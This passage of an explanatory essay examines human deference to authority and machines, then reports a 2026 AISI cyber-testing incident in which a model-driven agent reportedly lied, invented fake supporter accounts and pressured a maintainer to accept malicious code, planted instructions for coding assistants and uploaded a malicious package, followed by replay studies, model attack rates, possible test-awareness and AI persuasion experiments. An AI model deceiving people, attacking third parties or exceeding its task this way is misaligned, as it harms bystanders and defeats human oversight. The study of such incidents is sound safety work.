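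Researchers also dispute why people went on. Only the fourth phrase is plainly an order, and in Burger's study nobody who heard it continued. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher, two British psychologists, conclude that volunteers went on because they thought the research was worthwhile, and resisted when the experimenter merely gave commands. Burger's result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because people usually heard the fourth phrase only after resisting the other three, so those who heard it were the most stubborn volunteers. If Haslam and Reicher are right, though, someone who gives good-sounding reasons is harder to refuse than someone who gives orders, which matters when an AI system tries to persuade people.

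### Nurses and a telephoned overdose

Charles Hofling, an American psychiatrist, and his colleagues avoided the problem of disbelief by testing nurses who did not know they were in an experiment. In their 1966 study, a man who called himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses, each working on a different hospital ward in the evening. He asked each nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten and give a patient 20 milligrams. He said he was in a hurry and would sign the order when he arrived in about ten minutes. The label gave the usual dose as 5 milligrams and the maximum daily dose as 10. Hofling's team had made up the drug and filled the capsules with sugar.

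A nurse who obeyed would have broken several rules. The hospital did not allow telephoned orders for medicines, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and the dose was twice the maximum. She had also never heard of the doctor. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, and an observer stopped them on their way to the patient. When Hofling's team described the same call to other nurses, 10 of 12 said they would not have given the drug, and so did all 21 student nurses. Like Milgram's students, they badly underestimated how often people comply.

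About half of the nurses said afterwards that they had not noticed the dose limit. Others had read it and deferred to the doctor anyway. More courage would have helped those nurses, but the ones who missed the limit first needed something to draw their attention to it.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with three changes. The drug was Valium, a sedative that nurses knew well, and the caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff. The nurses could also talk to colleagues before acting. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose.

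Nurses should have found it easier to obey a doctor whose name they knew, so the other changes must have outweighed that one. A nurse who has given Valium many times can tell from experience that a dose is wrong, whereas with Astroten she had only the label to weigh against the doctor's order. A colleague who had not taken the call could judge the request without being swayed by the caller's hurry or authority. Rank and Jacobson also suggested that nurses in the 1970s had become readier to question doctors and more afraid of lawsuits. Their study changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. With 18 nurses in one study and 22 in the other, the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between 95% and 11% is far too large to be chance.

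Neither study included a correct order that looked odd. An unusually high dose is sometimes what a patient needs, and a ward where nurses query every such dose will treat some patients late. Consulting a colleague is less disruptive than refusing outright, because a valid order can still be carried out afterward.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Unlike a nurse, who can ring another ward, the operators of an air-defence battery may have only seconds to decide. In a Patriot battery, a computer classifies what the radar detects, and in automatic mode the battery fires missiles unless an operator intervenes. Nine of the Patriots' 11 engagements in Iraq in 2003 were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft.

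On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and would have been aimed at the battery. The electronic signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly did not work. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air. They had about a minute to decide, compared with the five seconds that ARI's proposed law would guarantee, and they accepted the computer's classification.

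In 2004, the Ministry of Defence's Board of Inquiry published findings that criticised the computer's criteria for this type of missile as too broad. It described the crew as fully trained, but found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and neglected threats specific to Iraq and how to identify false alarms. The Board also thought that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path would have changed and the computer would have reclassified it. The crew could therefore have tested the alarm by waiting, but they believed that waiting might kill them.

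On 2 April Patriots shot down an American Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre explains that after the Tornado's loss, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were available, although nobody had given an order to shoot. On this account, the operators gave up their veto without realising it.

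In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. That design made sense against a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. In Iraq, however, the nine missiles flew among some 41,000 sorties by friendly aircraft. If the computer mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, a rate invented for illustration, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would concern friendly aircraft. The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 was likewise weaker evidence of an attack because real attacks were rare.

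The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns for the Army, thought this would achieve little without better training. He found that crews practised set drills, but supervising an automated system requires the expertise to recognise when its answer is implausible. That expertise takes years to develop, and a crew that mostly watches a screen gets little practice at making judgments. His finding supports Bainbridge's account of operators being left with the tasks the designer could not automate.

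More human control would not have prevented every such disaster. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while crewmen under stress reported that it was descending towards them. The computer's data gave better grounds for holding fire than the crew's reports did. The Patriot crew, by contrast, accepted a mistake that a second look might have exposed.

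### Advice from a robot about whether to kill

We can't tell from accidents how often people defer to machines, because nobody counts the decisions that go well. Colin Holbrook and colleagues measured this deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Volunteers acted as drone operators and saw a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the volunteer could keep or change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers showed the volunteers pictures of the damage that drone strikes do to civilians and asked them to treat the task as real.

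The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed with volunteers, they reversed their judgment in most cases, about two-thirds according to the university. Because the robot disagreed with correct answers as often as with wrong ones, volunteers became substantially less accurate after hearing it. Someone who is right 70% of the time, hears disagreement half the time and gives way in two-thirds of those cases would end up right about 57% of the time, and most of the changes would turn a right answer into a wrong one. A robot in the same room had no more influence than one on a screen, and making the robot more humanlike raised trust only a little.

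Volunteers who believed the robot was more accurate than they were had good reason to defer to it. If a person is right 70% of the time and believes the robot is right 90% of the time, then when the two disagree, the person should conclude that their first answer has only about a 21% chance of being correct, so changing it is sensible. The volunteers' mistake was assuming that the robot was competent. The experiment gave them no results from which to learn otherwise, and they could not look at the image again. They were students and online participants. A trained officer might have asked for evidence of the robot's record, though the Patriot crews had training and trusted their computer anyway.

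Experience with AI changes how much people defer to it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly wary of it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. An organisation that gives thousands of staff a new tool and a short course may therefore leave many of them at the stage where overconfidence is greatest.

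The timing of advice also mattered in an experiment by Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024), in which people judged whether defendants were guilty. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who had recorded their own view before seeing it were more accurate than people who saw the advice first. Holbrook's volunteers had also answered first, yet most of them gave way. Agudo's participants may have done better because they could reread a written case, while Holbrook's had only their memory of a briefly shown image.

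In both Holbrook's and Agudo's experiments, the machine gave a short verdict. An AI system that argues for its conclusion could have more influence, or it could give the reader something to check.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

A false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN reporters Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the story public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on unnamed sources.

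Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, summarizes CNN's findings in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about information on the ship's cargo manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepted communications from government databases and misidentified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Officials discovered that AI had helped to produce the report, and that the chatbot had been wrong, only when they examined it more closely shortly before the planned operation.

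The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Officers are used to treating a report in that format as the work of someone who has weighed the sources. The format made the chatbot's guess look as if it came from a trusted source, as the name "Dr Smith" did for the overdose order in Hofling's experiment. Petrov knew the system that had produced his alarm, but readers of the finished report apparently had no sign that a chatbot had supplied its main claim.

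Accounts differ on how close the forces came to boarding the ship. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting it, but only two described armed personnel preparing to board. Ynetnews attributes both details to all four. *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, reports that armed soldiers were already in flight and that the discovery came minutes before the operation, which is more precise than the other summaries support. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarises an article by the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender and says the incident has not yet been independently verified. Its headline confuses the date of the story with that of the incident. The claim that the incident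 "almost started a war" comes from a single source. Boarding the ship could have caused a serious crisis, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows how it would have responded.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The type of chatbot may not matter much. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has said which checks the report passed before it reached the people planning the operation, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced an error.

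The most important gap in the published accounts is what prompted the closer look that exposed the mistake. Someone may have had a doubt and insisted on seeing the sources, or the rules may have required a final review before any boarding. One person's doubt would support the case for human judgment, but if the review was required, the credit belongs to the procedure, as it did when American officers checked the raw satellite data in 1979. Nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone refused an order. Officials with the authority to call off the operation apparently did so once they had the facts.

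### Did the human in the loop work?

Toyo Keizai cites the incident as evidence that keeping a human in the loop worked, because commanders retained the final decision and officials verified the intelligence before acting on it. Keating, writing for the AI newsletter Transformer in October 2026, takes almost the opposite view, calling the analyst's report an apparent textbook case of automation bias. They agree on the facts but are judging different people. The analyst missed the error, as did the officials who read the report and set the operation in motion, but someone at the end of the process caught it.

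One caught error is poor evidence that the arrangement is safe. Thorne notes in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* that, according to CNN's sources, such errors are not uncommon in the intelligence community. An error that nobody catches may never be discovered, especially if the suspected cargo has sunk. To judge how well the check works, we would need to know how many false reports went through for each one stopped, and no public source gives that number.

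Keating's reading fits the experiments, but it leaves open how much AI added. He quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming program at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She says there were always bad intelligence officers who passed on claims without asking where the data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to trace its sources. Thorne describes an experiment that supports part of this. He and his colleagues found that people without specialist knowledge could not tell a chatbot's wrong answers about physics from expertise. These people were in a similar position to Hofling's nurses, who did not know the drug Astroten, while a physicist would have been closer to a nurse who knew Valium.

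Keating also cites reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972* that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for choosing targets, although it made mistakes as much as 10% of the time. Reviewers who approve everything do not reduce that error rate. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security unless the person can exercise proper judgment. One of CNN's sources complained that the military has no real guidance on how a human in the loop is supposed to prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

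The Pentagon is meanwhile pressing for more speed. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months. Units use different tools under different rules, with no common standard for checking their output. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to deliver quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily.

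In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that existing AI systems could help to start a nuclear war by amplifying the blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. The ship incident illustrates the first danger, but officials had time to look again. Rank and Jacobson's nurses also had time to ask a colleague, and a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. A leader with a few minutes and hundreds of confidently worded summaries might have the authority to refuse but no practical way to find out which summary was false.

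## A software maintainer under pressure from an AI agent in July 2026

People believed the wrong answers they received from the Patriot computer and from the chatbot that misidentified a ship's cargo. In late July 2026, two people doubted an AI agent, and it responded by arguing and inventing supporters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of the agent, which ran on Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic supplies only to approved organisations. During the test, the agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real program unrelated to the exercise. A student warned that the code was harmful, and the developer in charge of the program rejected it.

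The program was open source, so anyone could read its code and propose changes. A proposed change takes effect only when a maintainer, the person who looks after the project, accepts it. This makes the maintainer a human in the loop, and rejecting bad changes is part of the job. Refusing was within procedure here, because no rule required the maintainer to accept the change. The case is evidence about the other claim, that the person is the part of the system that can be persuaded, because the agent needed someone's approval and tried for days to get it by deception.

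### What AISI was testing

AISI had each AI agent try to break into a simulated company network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the most the models could do. Neither developer offers its model to the public in that configuration.

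In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single long effort. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether the two models ran under matching conditions, so the totals are a poor basis for comparing them. AISI says the most serious attempts failed, and it has found no evidence of real-world harm.

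The exercise was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the exercise could not be solved within the rules. That does not fully explain what happened, because some agents had the instructions they needed and went outside the rules anyway. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, an instruction AISI had thought unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

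Although its methods were unauthorised, the agent was pursuing the task AISI had set, so it was not a rogue AI in the strict sense, as some press reports had described it. None of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. The people the agent wrote to could not have known whether it was rogue, and a rogue AI could put the same kind of pressure on them.

### Thirty-four hours of pressure

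According to The Hacker News, the agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and, because of a coincidence of names, wrongly concluded that software by outside developers offered a way into the simulated network. It then spent 34 hours trying to get harmful code into one developer's program, a network scanner called myNetwork.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, found the proposed change by chance. More than 20 employers had turned him down for internships that summer, and he was looking for open-source projects to help with. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carries a Reuters interview with him, says he posted a public warning on the project's page. The agent replied that the code was harmless. It then posed as a second user who had reviewed the code and found nothing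 wrong, and used its first account to thank that user for the independent check.

The agent's replies were polite and detailed. In one, it wrote, "I don't think your warning is fair". Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, says this was addressed to a maintainer, but the agent was probably answering Demir, who had given the warning. The agent rewrote its proposal to remove the evidence and claimed that the harmful code was left over by accident from private testing. It also wrote privately to developers under invented names. Thubron, in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, adds that the agent signed one message in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish-speaking maintainer.

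According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Demir began to doubt his own conclusion when both users contradicted him. He ran the code in an isolated environment and analysed it with Claude's help, which confirmed his suspicion that it was malicious. The maintainer also found this and closed the request for security reasons. Demir had assumed throughout that he was arguing with a human hacker. "I didn't think that an AI could be capable of lying to real developers," he told Reuters.

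Accounts differ on who caught the code. AISI credits the maintainer and also mentions a member of the public who tested it. The Reuters interview presents Demir's warning as the turning point. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) says the maintainer refused twice, once before the invented users appeared and once after. If Infobae is right, the maintainer deserves more credit than Reuters gives. No published interview with the maintainer settles whether they would have spotted the code alone.

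### Why the refusal held

The agent could describe the code however it liked, but it could not control what the code did on Demir's machine. Holbrook's volunteers gave in to a robot partly because they could not look at the image again. Demir could check the code as often as he wanted, and he did not have to decide which user sounded more expert. He had already seen the earlier version of the proposal when the agent rewrote it, and a version without the harmful part would have done no harm.

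A second person also spoke up, as the nurses' colleagues could in Rank and Jacobson's study. But the agent faked the same kind of support by inventing a colleague. At one point the page showed two users in favour of the change and one against, so a maintainer who simply counted opinions would have accepted it. Demir's opinion deserved more weight because anyone could repeat his test.

The maintainer may have had little reason to trust Demir, a stranger who was new and looking for work. Ignoring all strangers would have kept out the agent's proposal, but also Demir's warning. Maintainers who respond to such incidents by closing their projects to outsiders would lose future warnings as well as honest contributions.

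The maintainer could have left the request open for weeks while someone examined it, with almost no harm, because the network scanner would have kept working without the proposed change. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, had feared that delay would be fatal.

The maintainer also had no duty to accept anything. To refuse, Milgram's volunteers had to defy an experimenter who kept telling them to continue, and Hofling's nurses would have had to defy a doctor, but a maintainer can keep code out by doing nothing. Wrongly rejecting a good change does little harm, because the contributor can explain it and try again. An engineer who must clear an agent's requests before a deadline, with customers waiting, has much less freedom to say no.

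The incident does not show whether people resist this kind of deception better than software does, because the agent also planted instructions for the developers' AI coding assistants, and AISI has found no harm from those either. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Security scanners installed the package, which exposed credentials that the model used to enter a real company's database. Apparently nobody had to approve the package before the scanners ran it. A human reviewer might have stopped it, though scanners exist to handle more packages than people could read.

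### How much one refusal proves

AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier. Demir's presence was as much a matter of chance as Arkhipov's on B-59. Nobody had assigned him to check the code, and he was on the page because he needed a better portfolio.

The agent was also clumsy in places. It attacked people who had no connection with its task, and it offered new versions of the harmful code after others had already exposed it. Each new version gave a suspicious reader another chance to catch it. Maxie Reynolds, a security expert who spoke to Reuters, was nevertheless struck by how strategic the deception was. Both judgments seem fair, because the agent planned its approach to people carefully but was wrong about whose software it was attacking. An agent that made fewer mistakes would be a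 harder test of human refusal.

An agent that persuades poorly can still succeed by trying many times. Suppose each maintainer rejects harmful code 95% of the time and an agent approaches 20 projects. If the maintainers decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is about 64%. At a 99% rejection rate, it falls to about 18%. A human con artist gets tired or runs out of time, but an agent can keep trying for as long as someone pays for the computing. The agent in AISI's test considered starting again under a new identity, and Infobae reports that its run ended because its allotted time ran out.

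Successful deceptions are also less likely to become known. This problem is fairly small within AISI's own test, because staff reviewed all 122 runs and would probably have found a success. Outside such tests, nobody has a complete record. Even failed deceptions can go unrecognised. AISI discovered the attack on 28 July through unusual network traffic, and had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Demir thought he had caught a human hacker, and would have told the story that way if AISI had not corrected him. One known refusal is therefore very weak evidence of how often people refuse, and controlled experiments on AI persuasion are a better source.

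### Replaying the attack

Arkhipov stopped a dangerous order by persuading the man who gave it. Demir and the maintainer might have hoped to stop the agent by convincing it that it was harming real people, but two reports published on 23 October 2026 suggest that this would rarely have worked. Anthropic, which developed the model, examines its behaviour in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI researchers' own study. Both teams had a stake in the incident, and AISI has arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to review it as well.

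Both teams replayed the run by returning to an earlier point in the record and letting the model continue from there many times, with simulated responses so that nothing reached real people. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it periodically condenses its earlier work into notes and continues from those. The researchers could edit these notes to test what would have happened if the model had received certain information earlier.

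Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. According to Infobae, the rate fell to 13% when a warning that the actions could harm real people was added to the notes before the attack began. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this effect "momentum". After several steps, the model's own progress notes described the plan as already validated, and later signs of harm had little influence.

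Järviniemi and colleagues began their replays when the model was about to submit the harmful code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to its notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. When they asked the model directly about the maintainer, with about four additions it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions.

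A direct prohibition worked much better than facts about harm. When the researchers added a section to the model's own notes telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. An outsider such as Demir could supply facts about harm, but he had no authority over the agent and, unlike the researchers, was not writing in its notes.

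A warning cut attacks to 13% in Anthropic's replays but made no difference in AISI's. Anthropic's warning came before the model had started on the attack, while AISI's additions came when only the submission remained. Momentum would explain why a warning worked early but failed late, though the teams' edits were also worded differently, which may also have mattered.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often justified its actions by stating that the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, from which it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. Human developers who use Claude keep such files too, so the file was not evidence of that. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated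 reasoning" and think training that rewards finishing tasks may cause it, but they acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect.

### Newer models

AISI's researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. In each, a model received a cybersecurity task with a clearly stated target and notes on failed attempts. The researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. The table lists each company's models roughly from older to newer.

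| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better, while OpenAI's rate rose with each model, but neither trend is certain. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested for alignment, or whether it would behave as its developers intend. Anthropic's newer models did so much more often, and they may have behaved well because they suspected a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the responses it was getting were fabricated,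 so it might attack less often if it believed the targets were real, though its attacks still went outside its instructions.

The low rates in this table also don't fully carry over to the replays of the July incident. In the replays, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack even in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Of the seven models whose results the researchers thought reliable enough to report, only Opus 5.5 never attacked. Some of the gap may be because the replays started with an attack already prepared, whereas the scenarios left the model to develop one.

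Models also differed in why they stopped. When OpenAI's two newest models or any of the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 held back from an attack, their reasoning mostly described it as harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5's rate of 0% may therefore reflect difficulty more than restraint. A maintainer who reads each change before accepting it is also a practical obstacle, which a project removes when it accepts changes automatically.

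## How well AI systems persuade people in experiments

The maintainer's rejection of an AI agent's code in July 2026 is a single case. Experiments can measure how often persuasion works, because researchers can put thousands of people through similar conversations and compare them with a control group. In most of these studies, an AI system tries to change an opinion or win a small donation, and in the best recent ones it does better than professional persuaders. Getting an engineer to break a security rule is harder, and the studies provide only indirect evidence about it.

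### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments comparing human persuaders with leading AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The experiments involved 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary volunteers, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The experts could prepare and compete for cash bonuses.

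In the first three experiments, each participant exchanged messages with one persuader for about 14 minutes on a British policy question. The researchers did not say whether the persuader was a person or an AI. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

AI moved people about 14 points further than the control conversation. The debaters' effect was 6 points smaller than the AI's. Canvassers moved people 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than AI. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments, but the coached debaters still trailed the AI by about 4 points.

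In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for for years. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and people who had talked to AI gave about 21p more.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found almost no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. It covered few studies, and the results depended heavily on the model, the subject and the design of the conversation. This result is compatible with the later finding of an AI advantage if that advantage appears mainly with newer models in long exchanges. Much of the evidence for the advantage comes from overlapping teams at AISI and the University of Oxford, so replication by an unconnected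 group would be valuable.

### Average shifts and people who change sides

An average shift of 14 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. An approval is either given or withheld, so the number of people whose decision changes matters more than the average shift.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a model to argue for or against it. In their first study, which used a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. They also published the full distribution of changes, in which only 7% of people moved 40 points or more towards the theory, while 16% moved that far away from it. Most of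 the people the model misled came to think that the theory might be partly true, which is far from acting on it.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI converted 48% of the people who had initially opposed its position. That sounds much larger than 14 points, but anyone who starts just short of the midpoint needs only a small shift to change sides. For donations, the share of people affected makes AI's advantage look smaller. AI raised the share who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and much of its advantage came from larger gifts.

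### Arguing for right and wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with a quiz. Quiz questions, unlike political opinions, have right answers, so they can show whether people resist bad arguments better than good ones. Quiz takers chose between two answers to each of ten questions and earned money for being right. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding, argued for the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the wrong answer on the rest. The quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful.

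The table gives the share of correct answers. Its last two columns apply signal detection theory to these averages, treating each argument as a request that the quiz taker accepts or rejects. A hit is rejecting a wrong argument and a false alarm is rejecting a right one, so a higher *c* means people accept arguments more readily. This calculation is approximate and does not come from the paper.

| Quiz takers | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*; higher is more lenient) |
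|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with no persuader | 70.2% | 70.2% | 1.06 | 0 |
| With a paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.06 | 0.40 |

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, so Claude turned at least one in five right answers into wrong ones. A paid human arguing for the wrong answer lowered accuracy by about half as much.

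People told right answers from wrong ones about as well with Claude as they did alone, but they became more willing to accept whatever it argued for. Being stricter about what they accept could make up for that, but this offers little reassurance about a rogue AI. Claude argued for the truth about half the time, which offset most of the harm to the quiz takers' total scores, but a rogue AI could use its false arguments only on the requests that matter.

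Claude's advantage over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, almost entirely on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer despite a false argument from Claude, their rate of agreement with it fell from 73% to 61%. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people quickly come to trust a machine less after catching it in a false argument.

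### Facts in bulk

AI's main advantage appears to be the amount of information it can produce. Against the debaters, the AI wrote messages of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

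That restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Two other results suggest that the number of claims did. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness and predicted it better than the number of words did. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 76,977 people, compared eight styles of persuasion. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less persuasive than facts.

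Liu and colleagues instead attributed models' persuasiveness to words of total conviction, such as "completely". But the AI won its contest with the debaters while using fewer such words than they did.

The same study of 76,977 people tested several other possible influences:

- A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.
- A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points.
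- Special training for persuasion raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which put it level with a much larger commercial one.
- Tailoring the argument to the person's stated views, age, politics and similar details added less than half a point on average.

When the researchers asked one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of producing so many claims, because telling a model to make things up made it neither more nor less persuasive. In the contest with the debaters, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was false.

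Lies help persuade people when the conclusion is false. When Costello and colleagues told a standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. An AI seeking approval for something harmful is in a similar position to one promoting a conspiracy theory. An honest account of the request would work against it, so it has to make false statements that the reviewer may be able to check.

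In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of appealing to it. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. A filter for manipulative language would therefore be a poor substitute for checking facts. The results also varied between countries and between health, finance and public policy, so studies of British political opinion may not apply to a company's security team.

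### Warnings, labels and training

A short warning may make AI much less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, people who saw a warning changed their political views about half as much as those who did not. Also telling people which side the model would argue for gave no clear extra protection. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Its political questions mostly had reasonable arguments on both sides, so the result may not apply to claims about a server or a cargo.

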